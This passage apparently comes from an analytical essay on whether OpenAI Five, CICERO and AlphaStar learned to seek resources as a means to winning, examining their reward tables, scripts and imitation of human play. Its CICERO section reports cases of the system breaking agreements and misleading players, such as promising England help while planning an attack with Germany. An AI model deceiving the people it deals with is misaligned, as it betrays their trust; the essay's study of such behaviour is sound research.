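OpenAI Five's best policy under this reward may therefore differ from the policy that wins most often, and may gather more gold than winning requires. Subtracting the enemy's average and shrinking the late rewards reduce this difference but don't remove it. Berner and colleagues thought the reward had probably influenced how the agents played. Because the agents were rewarded for gaining gold, OpenAI Five can't support claim (a), that machines can learn to acquire resources without an evolved drive or a reward for acquiring them.

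### Rewarded only for winning or losing

The run without a reward for gold is a better candidate. When OpenAI showed its bot for one-on-one Dota 2 in August 2017, few details of the training were public. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, assumed that the reward included partial credit for things such as gold, experience or health. If the bot had learned from wins and losses alone, he wrote, "that would be insane", though he did not quite rule it out.

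His guess about the bot was right, but OpenAI reported in 2018 that it had later trained a one-on-one agent with a win-only reward. The agent learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while partway through, but it still reached the level of semi-professional players. Its rating was 70, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-on-one bot.

Berner and colleagues repeated the test on a small scale in the full five-on-five game. They switched off all the partial rewards and lengthened the horizon to an hour, at which a win half an hour away keeps about 61% of its value. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a system that rates players from the results of their games. On their scale, an agent that acts at random has a rating of 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning roughly 80% of games. (The ratings from the one-on-one test are not comparable.)

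The win-only agent reached a rating of 155. It consistently beat a scripted bot rated about 100, which could beat beginners but not amateurs. The agent was about six of those 8.3-point steps above the bot and twelve below the version of OpenAI Five that defeated the world champions, which was rated 254. The win-only agent also needed far more games to learn than an otherwise similar agent with the shaped reward and a 180-second horizon.

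Berner and colleagues watched the win-only agent's games and judged that it was less effective early on but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. The run shows that an agent can learn to play Dota 2 fairly well without a reward for resources. However, they did not report how much gold it gathered, how many last hits it landed or how many towers it took, so the run does not show that the agent learned to seek resources.

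The agent very likely collected some gold, because heroes receive it steadily in small amounts. A team that wins fights also gets gold from the heroes it kills, so an agent that pursued only fights could still become rich. A script bought the items in OpenAI's system, so gold made a hero stronger even if the agent had never learned to use it.

The weak early game could be explained in two ways. Players do much of their patient gathering in the opening minutes, so the agent may have played them badly because it had not learned to gather. Or it may have gathered reasonably well but made other mistakes, since the opening is furthest from the only reward and therefore the hardest part to learn. Counting last hits per minute would help to distinguish these explanations, particularly if the agent were compared with a second one trained in a version of the game where gold buys nothing. If the first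 agent went out of its way for last hits and the second did not, the first would have learned to value gold for what it buys.

An observation from 2018 suggests that such learning can happen. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach its one-on-one bot *creep blocking*, in which a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down. The creeps then meet the enemy closer to the hero's own tower, where it is safer to fight and farm. A team member left a two-on-two agent training while on vacation and returned to find that it had learned to block creeps without that reward. The agent learned to gain better ground because it was useful, but OpenAI did not describe its other rewards. If they included gold, as the one-on-one bot's rewards included last hits, the agent may have blocked creeps to earn more gold.

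### When winning and reward came apart

OpenAI Five beat good players despite at least one serious error in its shaped reward. A bug gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25, then the highest level in the game. A forum user, jsevillamol, in *jsevillamol's shortform*, cited this as evidence against the common view that training magnifies small errors in a goal, but called the case "hardly conclusive". The evidence is weaker still because heroes reach level 25 only late in long games, so the bug would have affected few decisions. OpenAI did not say whether heroes near that level had begun to avoid gaining experience, as the bug should have taught them to do.

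Berner and colleagues accidentally found a clearer gap between reward and winning. Early in the project, they tried choosing the team spirit at random for each game from four values, and they gave the network 128 learned numbers to represent each value. They soon abandoned the idea, but their tools could not easily remove parts of a network, so they left in one set of 128 numbers that no longer carried any information about the game.

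Much later, a team member who was debugging a failed change to the network replaced those numbers with zeros. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one. When the team moved the numbers in other, random directions, the agent always got worse. Berner and colleagues do not know why zero was special, but they think training did not find the improvement because the shaped reward was about the same with or without the zeros.

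The reward included winning, but winning slightly more often added little to it. Against an equal opponent, a hero's rewards for wins and losses average zero. At a win rate of 55%, they average 0.5 a game, which at τ = 1 equals the reward for about 417 gold gathered by the team at the start of the game. A slightly smaller lead in gold, experience or towers could cancel this gain, and the discount made it smaller still for decisions early in the game. Training on the shaped reward might therefore do almost nothing to favor the agent that won more often.

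## OpenAI Five: farming, lanes and towers in play

OpenAI's agents were rewarded for gold, but at several stages of training they left some of it uncollected. They fought when they could have been farming (killing creeps for gold and experience), gave up income to attack towers, and used up items that human players save. Some of these choices are explained by other entries in the reward table, and others by scripts and training rules that OpenAI's engineers wrote.

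### From constant fighting to gathering when behind

In the first training games, the heroes walked aimlessly around the map. OpenAI reported in 2018 that farming and fights over the middle lane appeared after several hours. After several days, the agents moved heroes between lanes to gain an advantage and tried to steal bounty runes, which give gold, from their opponents. Coordinated attacks by all five heroes came later.

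Berner and colleagues warned that the agents' style is hard to analyze rigorously, and based their description on human players' comments. Early versions favored large group fights over saving up resources. They often won in under 20 minutes if they took an early lead. But if the opponents avoided fighting at first, the agents fell far behind and lost, often after more than 45 minutes.

The list of OpenAI Five's major matches fits this account. From June to August 2018, it played 12 games against human teams. It won seven, all in less than 32 minutes, and lost five that lasted between 35 and 53 minutes. One loss was to the professional team paiN Gaming at The International, the game's most important annual tournament. The agents made more kills than paiN in that game, according to TechRadar's *Pro gamers defeat Elon Musk's AI bots in Dota 2*. That October, OpenAI Five won two games of more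 than 48 minutes against another professional team, Team Lithium. This is only a rough check because the opponents differed in strength, but by then the agents could win a long game.

As training went on, the agents began to concentrate resources on their strongest heroes, as human teams do. They sought group battles when they were well ahead, and avoided fights to gather resources when they were behind. Other parts of the reward table could explain this switch, since gold earned the same reward whether a team was winning or losing. A team that is likely to lose a fight can expect deaths, at −1 each, and gains for the enemy, which OpenAI subtracted from the team's own reward. Farming therefore brings that team more reward than fighting, and the opposite may be true for a team with a large lead.

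### Five heroes in one lane

At one stage, apparently before June 2018, the agents kept all five heroes together in one lane and fought anyone they met. This earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the resources of the other two lanes. Berner and colleagues described this as a large local minimum, meaning that any small change made play worse, even though a very different strategy would have been better. For example, a single hero who left the group to farm would probably have met five enemies alone and died.

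OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from its agents' rewards, which may have made the habit of staying together harder to break. In training, the agents played against copies that also stayed together, so both teams lost the same income and neither fell behind in reward.

The designers responded with *lane assignments*. In each training game, they randomly assigned each hero to some of the lanes and subtracted 0.15 from its reward for every second it spent outside them. In the 2018 version, the penalty stopped at a random point in the game. Each piece of gold earned a reward of 0.006, so the penalty cancelled out the reward for 1,500 gold a minute. A hero that could farm 400 gold a minute in its assigned lane would have had to farm more than 1,900 elsewhere to gain by leaving.

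The developers therefore pushed the heroes to spread out, at least at first. The agents also received their lane assignments as an input, so they could learn to follow them without learning why an empty lane was worth occupying.

Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without lane assignments and found that the assignments did little to improve the agents' skill. They concluded that the rule may not have been necessary. The agents trained without it may have learned to spread out for the extra income, or they may have stayed together and played about as well anyway. The comparison measured skill and not where the heroes stood, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

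The designers also had to help the agents learn to kill Roshan, a powerful creature that stays in one place on the map. Killing it yields the Aegis, an item that brings its holder back to life. The published reward table gives 5 for gaining the Aegis, the same as for winning the game. Early agents were too weak to kill Roshan, and by the time they were strong enough, they would already have learned never to approach it. OpenAI set Roshan's health randomly between zero and its full value in training games, so that it was sometimes easy to kill.

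### Farming given up for towers

In June 2018, the agents were still weak at last hits. William Lee, a professional commentator known as Blitz, rated this skill about average among Dota players. But the agents chose targets much as professionals do, and gave up farming income to group together and attack towers. OpenAI took this behavior as support for its belief that the system was "truly optimizing over a long horizon", writing that long-term rewards such as map control often require giving up short-term ones such as gold.

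However, OpenAI also rewarded the agents for destroying towers, and that reward arrived quickly. The table below compares it with farming, using the published weights and assuming each hero can farm 400 gold a minute. The 2018 weights may have differed slightly.

| Tower in a lane | Reward for each hero | Gold per hero that earns the same | Time to farm that gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.25 | 375 | 56 seconds |
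| Second | 3 | 500 | 75 seconds |
| Third | 4.5 | 750 | 113 seconds |

If five heroes can reach and destroy the first tower in less than 56 seconds, the attack earns more reward than farming, even if it has no effect on who wins. The rewards for gold and towers shrink at the same rate, so this comparison holds throughout a game. Counting the experience heroes gain by farming would lower the 56-second limit, and counting the gold they get for a tower would raise it.

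An agent does not need to plan far ahead to make this trade. During the 2018 training run, OpenAI raised the time over which a future reward loses half its value from 46 seconds to five minutes. Even at 46 seconds, a reward half a minute away keeps about 64% of its value. The agents also received most of a tower's reward before the tower fell. OpenAI's observation is therefore what one would expect whether the agent had a long horizon or planned only a minute ahead.

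Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for plans inside the agent by training small additional networks to predict from its internal memory which buildings each hero would soon help to destroy. The networks could often do this 30 to 90 seconds in advance, and their predictions improved as OpenAI Five trained. In one game against OG, the reigning world champions, they predicted an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before OpenAI Five was about to carry it out. In another, they stopped predicting an attack when an enemy hero arrived to defend the tower.

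This suggests that the agents prepared their attacks on towers rather than just hitting whatever was near. But some of the attacks may have been predictable from the state of the game alone, without any plan in the agent's memory. Raiman and colleagues did not report a comparison with networks that saw only the game state, which would help to settle this. They also listed destroying towers among the agent's future rewards, alongside winning, so planning to take a tower does not show that the agent valued it only as a means to victory.

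Longer horizons raised a skilled agent's win rate, which is better evidence of long-term optimization, although the gains diminished at the longest horizons. Berner and colleagues concluded that the agent could learn which actions led to rewards 6 to 12 minutes in the future. They also trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with horizons of no more than six minutes, and it still won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

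Another of the 2018 observations is harder to explain by tower rewards. The agents repeatedly gave up their own *safe lane*, the side lane that is easier to defend, in exchange for control of the enemy's. If each team destroys one outer tower, the two rewards cancel out, so the exchange helps the agents only if they gain something else from it. According to OpenAI, the exchange forced the fighting onto the side that was harder for the opponents to defend. Lee said he had learned this tactic only after eight years of play, when a professional team told him about it. The agents seem to have treated the enemy's lane as a better place to gain other things, although those probably included gold and further towers, which OpenAI also rewarded.

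### Sharing gold and spending it

Human teams usually give most of the gold to a few *core* heroes and little to *support* heroes. In 2018, OpenAI noticed that its agents gave supports a lot of gold and experience early in the game, which let the team reach its peak strength sooner.

Dotabuff, a Dota statistics site, published the best outside analysis of the agents' farming, *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019), three days after the match against OG. Its writer rewatched both games and found that gold and levels were spread much more evenly among the agents' heroes than is normal for a human team, and that the agents' total was generally higher than OG's. The heroes that farmed better pulled ahead over time, but never by as much as in human teams. The agents may therefore have concentrated resources more than they once had, as Berner and colleagues reported, but still less than professionals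 do.

Dotabuff linked the higher total to constant movement between lanes. When one of two heroes leaves a lane, the other still collects the experience there, so the team loses little. If the hero who leaves helps to kill an enemy elsewhere, the kill almost certainly earns more than the teleport scroll cost. Nothing in the lane assignments called for this movement, and they penalized heroes for leaving their lanes.

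The way the agents shared gold is better evidence of its instrumental value than the amount they gathered. Once team spirit reached 1, which hero took a piece of gold had no direct effect on the reward, so any preference for giving gold to one hero over another had to come from its later effects, such as winning fights or farming faster. Nobody has measured which of these effects mattered most.

The agents were also quick to spend. Berner and colleagues noted that they used up items and powerful abilities more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. Several features of the system encouraged this:

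- Agents kept the reward for gaining gold after spending the gold, so they had no direct incentive to save it.
- For much of the game, a script bought a new healing item whenever a hero used one.
- Healing itself earned a reward. Restoring a hero from half health to full was worth about 0.56 before the adjustments, as much as 94 gold.

Early training conditions may also have contributed. Until August 2018, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items, while a normal team shared one vulnerable courier. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the agents' high-pressure style to the extra couriers, which delivered a steady supply of healing items and let heroes keep attacking when they would normally have to retreat. OpenAI then switched to one courier but continued training the same agent, so the agent may have kept some of that style.

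The agents' most surprising expense was the *buyback*, a payment that returns a dead hero to the game immediately. Dotabuff observed that from about level nine, most of the agents' heroes bought back as soon as they died, often just to farm. Human players who do this are usually frustrated. Player.One, a gaming news site, quoted OpenAI's Greg Brockman on what usually happened in test games: "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose." A script controlled buybacks until December 2018, so the agents were deciding for themselves by the time of the OG match. Buying back also suits their reward, since a hero who returns sooner can gain more gold and experience.

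Scripts controlled much of the rest of the spending. They determined which items to buy, which items a hero kept ready for use, and the order in which it improved its abilities, and they controlled the courier. The agents learned to gather gold, but people had largely decided what it would buy. OpenAI's system used data from human games only to vary the scripted purchases during training, when the designers added items at random, in proportion to how often people bought them for that hero.

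### Results against human teams

OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0 on April 13, 2019, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. It had lost both its games at The International in 2018, and OpenAI attributed the improvement since then to eight times as much training computation. The new version won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 version.

The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) reported that OG and the agents were level in gold and kills for the first half of their first game, which suggests that the agents' advantage in farming was small or came late. At about 18 minutes, the agents killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered in the middle lane and advanced. Johan Sundstein of OG, who plays as N0tail, said afterward that his team had needed to split the agents up. Irpan (2019) quoted him as expecting to win "very very reliably" if OG could play 50 games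 against them.

The public could look for such weaknesses from April 18 to 21, when 3,193 teams played OpenAI Five in 7,257 games. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the games and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Berner and colleagues counted the 3,140 games that the humans abandoned as wins for the agents. Without those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

The agents farmed well enough to win, but these results don't show that their approach was better than the human one. Dotabuff thought they had won mostly through split-second decisions, such as attacking the same target together and calculating how long a hero could survive. As with AlphaStar's surplus workers, an agent that wins most fights can win the game even with an inefficient economy. The matches used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and Irpan warned that strategies learned with so few might not carry over to the full game.

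## CICERO: supply centers as both army and score in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, supply centers both sustain a player's army and count toward winning, so it is much harder than in StarCraft II or Dota 2 to finish with many resources and still lose. CICERO is therefore the skeptics' strongest example among the four systems, because the rules directly reward capturing centers.

### One province, three uses

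The board divides Europe on the eve of World War I into 75 regions, 34 of which contain supply centers. Seven players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Each player starts with three or four centers and the same number of units, which are armies or fleets. A game year has two rounds of movement, in spring and fall, and an adjustment in winter, when players with more centers than units may build and players with fewer must disband the excess. Anyone who reaches 18 centers, a majority, wins outright.

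Before each round of movement, the players negotiate privately in pairs, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. Then they all submit their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring region, or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. Fleets can also carry armies across water. The side with more support wins a contested region, and equal support normally means nobody moves. An army that attacks a defended region alone therefore fails, but with one supporter it succeeds if the defender has none. *Diplomacy* is designed so that a player is unlikely to win without help from other players, according to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021).

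Suppose Germany and France each have six centers and six units, and Germany takes Belgium from France. In winter, Germany can build a seventh unit and France has to disband one, which would leave seven units against five. Germany also needs 11 more centers to win instead of 12. The capture gives Germany territory, military strength and progress toward victory, so an observer could not tell from the move alone which of them Germany was after.

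### Scoring a game that nobody wins

Experienced players often stop a leader from reaching 18, so many games end without an outright winner. The games in CICERO's league stopped at the end of 1908, and the league then used *sum-of-squares scoring*:

score of player i = C_i² / ΣC_j²

Here C_i is the number of centers that player i holds, and the sum covers all seven players. If a player reaches 18 centers, that player scores 100% and the others score nothing.

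If the players finish with 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 3 and 0 centers, the squares of those counts add up to 234, so the leader scores 100/234, or 42.7%. The table shows how one more capture would change the leader's score.

| Last capture of the game | Leader's centers | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 42.7% |
| Leader takes one from the second player | 11 | 50.4% |
| Leader takes one from a player with three | 11 | 48.4% |
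| A player with three takes one from the second player | 10 | 44.2% |

With squaring, the leader's eleventh center adds 7.7 percentage points to its score if it comes from the second player, compared with 2.9 if the score were simply a player's share of the 34 centers. A player with three centers who made the same capture would gain only 3.2 points. The rule therefore rewards growth well short of victory, especially for players who are already large. The last row shows that the leader can also gain without capturing anything, because the score depends on how evenly the rivals divide the remaining centers.

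Reaching 18 supply centers still brings a large bonus. A player with 17 centers whose rivals hold 10 and 7 scores 66%, and one more center raises that to 100%.

### What CICERO maximized

CICERO has a strategic half, which chooses its orders, and a language model, which writes its messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how the strategic half worked on each turn:

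1. A network trained on human games estimated which orders each player was likely to give, based on the board, recent moves and CICERO's own conversations. The program kept 35 candidate sets of orders for each player.
2. CICERO took the other players one at a time and refined its predictions. It assumed that each of them was trying both to raise their own expected score and to play as a person would. A promise therefore counted for less if the player stood to gain by breaking it.
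3. The program drew 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders from these predictions. It gave more weight to combinations that would make sense if some of those players had made private agreements.
4. CICERO then compared its own candidate orders against these combinations and chose the best.

The comparison relied on a value function that predicts the final score of all seven players. CICERO learned it through self-play in which the copies exchanged no messages, because generating dialogue would have cost too much computation. The quantity that CICERO maximized when it chose its orders was

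u_i(a_i, π_−i) + λ log τ_i(a_i)

where a_i is a set of orders for its units and π_−i is the predicted play of the other six. The first term, u_i, is the final score that the value function predicts. In the second, τ_i(a_i) is the estimated probability that a human in the same position, after the same conversations, would give those orders. Bakhtin and colleagues set λ, the weight of this second term, at 0.003.

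Suppose a human would choose orders A ten times as often as orders B. The second term then favors A by 0.003 × ln 10, which is about 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points of the final score. CICERO would choose B only if it expected B to bring at least that much more. In the scoring example, one center was worth between 5 and 8 points at the end of the game, so this term alone would rarely have stopped CICERO from taking one. (Human play also shaped the candidate orders and the value function.)

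The scoring formula does not reward a capture when it happens. A center held in 1903 mattered only because CICERO might still hold it in 1908 or use the extra unit to take others. Like AlphaStar, CICERO received its reward only at the end of the game, but the reward counted centers as well as outright wins. Armies and fleets are a clearer example of instrumental value because the formula ignores them.

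Noam Brown of the CICERO team confirmed in a December 2022 Reddit discussion, where the team posted as MetaAI_Official, that CICERO always tries to maximize its own score, apart from the penalty for departing from human-like play. If every option has the same expected score, for example because CICERO is certain to lose, it plays as a person might and may retaliate against those who attacked it. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, made a stronger claim in Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans*, saying that revenge never motivates CICERO. On Brown's account, CICERO may take revenge, but it will give up very little of its score to do so.

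### Messages that help with captures

CICERO's language model wrote each message to fit an *intent*, a set of planned orders for CICERO and for the player receiving the message. CICERO first listed the orders that the other player seemed reasonably likely to give, then picked the ones that gave CICERO the highest expected score. If CICERO planned to move into Bulgaria with Italy's help, the model would ask Italy for support.

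Filters then removed many of the candidate messages. One filter estimated how each message would probably change the other players' actions, and deleted messages that lowered the expected score of CICERO's planned orders. Its main purpose was to stop CICERO from revealing its attacks to their targets.

Bakhtin and colleagues measured the effect on cooperation by comparing CICERO's orders in the league with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before any player had sent a message. The table gives averages per game.

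| Supports between players | CICERO | CICERO before talking | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports given to other players | 6.9 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Supports given or received that changed the result | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Supports given or received for a move that the other side actually made | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

CICERO supported other players as often as people did, even though such support can help a rival capture a center. Talking increased the number of well-matched supports for moves by a quarter, but human players still made about a third more than CICERO. Most of this cooperation would be useful to an agent that maximized its final score, as long as other players were likely to return the help, but not to one that only took whatever was in reach.

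### The league games

CICERO played 40 games in an online league between August 19 and October 13, 2022. It played anonymously, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, and sent about 130 messages a game, according to Meta's *AI GAMEPLAY* page. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

CICERO ranked tenth of the 83 participants in the league. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game, and a single good game can produce a very high average. Among the 19 participants with at least five games, CICERO came second to a player who averaged 35% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

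These scores don't show how many centers CICERO usually held. An average of 25.8% could come from finishing most games with about eight centers, or from a few outright wins and many poor results.

### Tactics more than negotiation

Simulated games suggest that CICERO's evaluation of positions contributed more to its score than its messages did. Bakhtin and colleagues put one altered agent in games with six normal copies of CICERO, where an equally strong player would score 14.3%. An agent that neither wrote messages nor took account of them scored 10.5%, while one that used messages but had learned its value function from human games, without self-play, scored 8.2%.

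Sending messages made a much bigger difference when CICERO played against six agents trained to imitate people. It scored 32% with messages and 13.7% without them. When the designers let it send about four times as many messages, it scored 50.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues thought the imitators were easy to exploit because they had learned to associate many friendly messages with friendly behavior, though human players may be harder to win over this way.

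Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran the best later test with people, reported in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. In each of 24 games, two to four humans played against copies of CICERO, which filled the remaining places. The humans knew they were facing a machine, but not which players it controlled. CICERO won 20 of the games. Because it filled 99 of the 168 places, it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good.

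The average number of centers at the end of these games is stronger evidence, because it compares humans and CICERO in the same role.

| Power | Human players | CICERO |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

CICERO finished with more centers on average than the human players in every role, although its lead was tiny for Italy. Some averages come from very few games, as only five of the human players played England.

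Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of CICERO, with three copies able to send messages in each game. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers on average. The most useful kind of message added only 0.2 centers over random messages from old games, and given the uncertainty, the true effect could have been zero.

CICERO was less persuasive than people. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded what every player intended to do before each negotiation, to see whose plans changed after a suggestion. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, while CICERO succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade them. CICERO was also hard to persuade, and human attempts to change its plans succeeded only 8.6% of the time.

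*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who studied one sample game and judged CICERO's strategic engine mediocre at tactics and worse at long-term planning. He later added that he might be wrong, because a related engine had won a tournament played without messages. The supply center counts are also evidence against his criticism. CICERO gained its territory mostly by giving better orders and only partly by persuading other players to help.

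### Promises and betrayals

In the same Reddit discussion, MetaAI_Official acknowledged that CICERO doesn't always do what it has discussed with a player, because it may change its mind, but said that it does not intentionally lie. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disputed this after reading transcripts of its games. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. CICERO won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another game, CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia after the two had agreed not to fight. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO said that it had expected Russia to attack first.

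Park and colleagues called the first case premeditated because CICERO made its promise to England only after planning the attack with Germany. England was deceived whatever the cause, and the sequence looks like a plot, but CICERO's design suggests a less deliberate explanation. Its planner chose orders only for the current turn, and a model that imitated human players filled in the intentions for later turns. In the league, a separate machine also handled the conversation with each player, independently of the others. CICERO could therefore make incompatible promises without any part of the system having planned a betrayal. The filter would then tend to let through whichever messages left the victim exposed. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the writer Gwern making a similar point, that a system built from honest parts can still act deceptively.

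CICERO seems to have broken its word less often than people did. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program to compare promised moves with actual ones. It flagged 0.76% of CICERO's messages to humans as broken commitments, against 1.5% of messages between humans. Only about half of the flagged cases they checked were real, and the program could not detect a broken alliance unless someone had promised a particular move. Human players still suspected CICERO of lying more often than each other, in 14.4% of its messages against 7.1% of those from humans.

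Whether a player gains by betraying an ally for a center depends on what happens afterward, and CICERO was poorly equipped to judge this. Its value function took the board and recent orders as input, but not messages, so it could learn what usually follows an attack on a neighbor but not what follows a broken promise. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that CICERO did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Adam Lerer, another member of the team, said one reason for abandoning deception was that CICERO could not estimate how much later cooperation it would lose by telling a particular lie.

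### Passing up a center

If CICERO sometimes left an ally's center alone when it could have taken it, it may still have cared about centers, since taking one can lead to losing more. In the scoring example, suppose the leader has 10 centers and can take one from its ally in second place. If it keeps the peace, it stays at 10 centers and scores 42.7%. If it takes the center and the ally does not retaliate, it ends with 11 centers and scores 50.4%. If the ally instead joins with the third player to take back three centers, the final count is 8, 9, 7, 4, 3, 3 and 0, and the leader scores 28.1%.

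An agent that maximizes its score should attack if the chance of retaliation is below about 35%, while one that maximizes only its final center count should attack if that chance is below 33%. The two would behave almost identically, and both would often spare the ally.

Experts saw this kind of restraint in Diplodocus, an earlier Meta agent that played without messages and whose planning method CICERO adapted. For *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), three experts reviewed its games without being told which agent they were watching. One noticed that one version, Diplodocus-High, let weak allies survive when its units could easily have taken their centers. Another, who reviewed different games, found the same version "very much in it for itself". The restraint shows that the agent did not always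 take the nearest center, but it may still have been trying to hold as many as possible by the end.

A better test would use positions where taking an extra center lowers the agent's score. Suppose a rival has 17 centers and is about to take an eighteenth, while CICERO has 10 and the others have 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0. CICERO can use its one spare unit either to capture an eleventh center or to help block the rival. If it takes the center, the rival wins and CICERO scores nothing. If it blocks, it stays at 10 and scores 24.8%. An agent that pursued centers for their own sake would take the eleventh. Meta has released CICERO's code, so researchers could set up many such positions and count how often it takes the center.

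In a different position, maximizing score and maximizing the chance of winning would lead to different choices. A leader with 10 centers might be able to try an attack that has a 30% chance of winning the game outright and otherwise leaves it with nothing. An agent rewarded only for winning should attack if it has no better way to reach 18 centers, but CICERO should decline. The attack would give it an average score of 30%, and the leader already has 42.7%.

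Changing the scoring rule would test more directly whether an agent captures centers only as a means to something else. Under *draw-size scoring*, the other common system, all surviving players share the points equally if nobody reaches 18. The six survivors in the example would get 16.7% each, and the leader's eleventh center would add nothing by itself. It could still protect the leader, help to eliminate a rival or bring 18 within reach. An agent trained from the start under this rule would have only instrumental reasons to expand, much as AlphaStar did with its bases. On the final turn, when new units are no longer useful, it should no longer favor captures that neither eliminate a player nor decide who reaches 18. If it kept making them, habit or a learned preference for centers would be a better explanation than the score.

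## What AlphaStar and CICERO took from human play

Before AlphaStar and CICERO played against copies of themselves, they learned to predict the moves of human players, who build workers, add bases and capture supply centers in almost every game. Both systems may therefore have learned this behavior from people. If so, their play is weak evidence that a machine would seek resources on its own.

In later training, the designers also penalized both systems for straying too far from human play. This penalty matters more here than the initial imitation because it can preserve imitated habits that don't help an agent win, which self-play can otherwise remove.

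### Nearly a million replays

The Nature version of AlphaStar learned from 971,000 replays by players in roughly the top 22% by rating. Vinyals and colleagues then tuned it on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200, close to Wünsch's level. Without any reinforcement learning, this imitator was rated above 84% of ranked players, so it could already run a working economy.

The program also extracted a summary called *z* from each replay. It contained the player's build order, meaning the first 20 units and buildings they made, and a list of the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. In much of its later training, AlphaStar received a *z* from a randomly chosen human game and earned rewards for matching it. The build-order reward used *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list into another. If the human made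 a supply building, a barracks and a second base, an agent that makes a second barracks instead of the base is one edit away and earns less than one that matches the human exactly.

AlphaStar received no reward for owning a base, but it could earn one for adding a base when a human had done so. In its games on the public server, it played without a *z* and could choose its own strategy. Throughout the 44 days of training, however, it received a penalty whenever its action probabilities differed from the imitator's.

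### AlphaStar without human games

To find out how much the human data mattered, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller versions of AlphaStar with less of it. These agents played only Protoss against Protoss on one map. Their reinforcement learning stopped after 10 billion steps, which would take a few days at the reported training speed. The table gives Elo ratings for these agents and for the game's built-in computer opponents. A larger gap between two ratings means a more one-sided expected result.

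| Agent | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following *z* as well | 1,540 |

Imitation alone accounts for more than half of the gap between 149 and 1,540 points. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points without the penalty for straying from human play, and another 380 with it. AlphaStar therefore depended on human games throughout its training.

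The agent trained without human data was too weak to show whether an economy emerges without copying human play. It rated 149 points above the bot that never acts, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games by the paper's formula and about 70% by the standard Elo formula. If it neglected its economy, the most likely reason is that it had barely learned to play. An agent can learn the value of a worker from its results only if it can turn extra minerals into an army and win with it.

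The paper gives the agent's rating but not its worker counts. If the agent did gather minerals, we could infer little from that about capable machines. Its weakness also doesn't show that learning StarCraft II without human games is impossible, since it might have done much better with a longer run.

Vinyals and colleagues mention other full-game agents that used reinforcement learning but chose from high-level actions their designers had written by hand. Such an agent might need no replays, but it would still be a poor test if those actions included one for adding a base, because its designers would have told it that bases are worth considering.

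### The price of playing unlike a person

CICERO's human records were 125,261 online games of Diplomacy, about 40,000 of them with messages. When it predicted how a player would act, it assumed that the player was maximizing

u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D(π_i ‖ τ_i)

where π_i is the player's policy and π_−i the policies of the others. As before, u_i is the expected final score, τ_i the human-like policy (the *anchor*) and λ the weight of the penalty. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

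D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / τ(a)]

It is zero when the two policies match and grows as the player favors moves that people rarely make.

Suppose people in a certain position capture a neighbor's center 80% of the time and otherwise leave it alone. The value function predicts a final score of 20% after the capture, because the neighbor would retaliate, and 22% after leaving the center alone. With λ at 0.01, four possible policies compare as follows, in percentage points of the final score.

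| Policy | Expected score | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always capture | 20.0 | 0.2 | 19.8 |
| Capture 80% of the time, as people do | 20.4 | 0 | 20.4 |
| Capture 35% of the time | 21.3 | 0.5 | 20.8 |
| Never capture | 22.0 | 1.6 | 20.4 |

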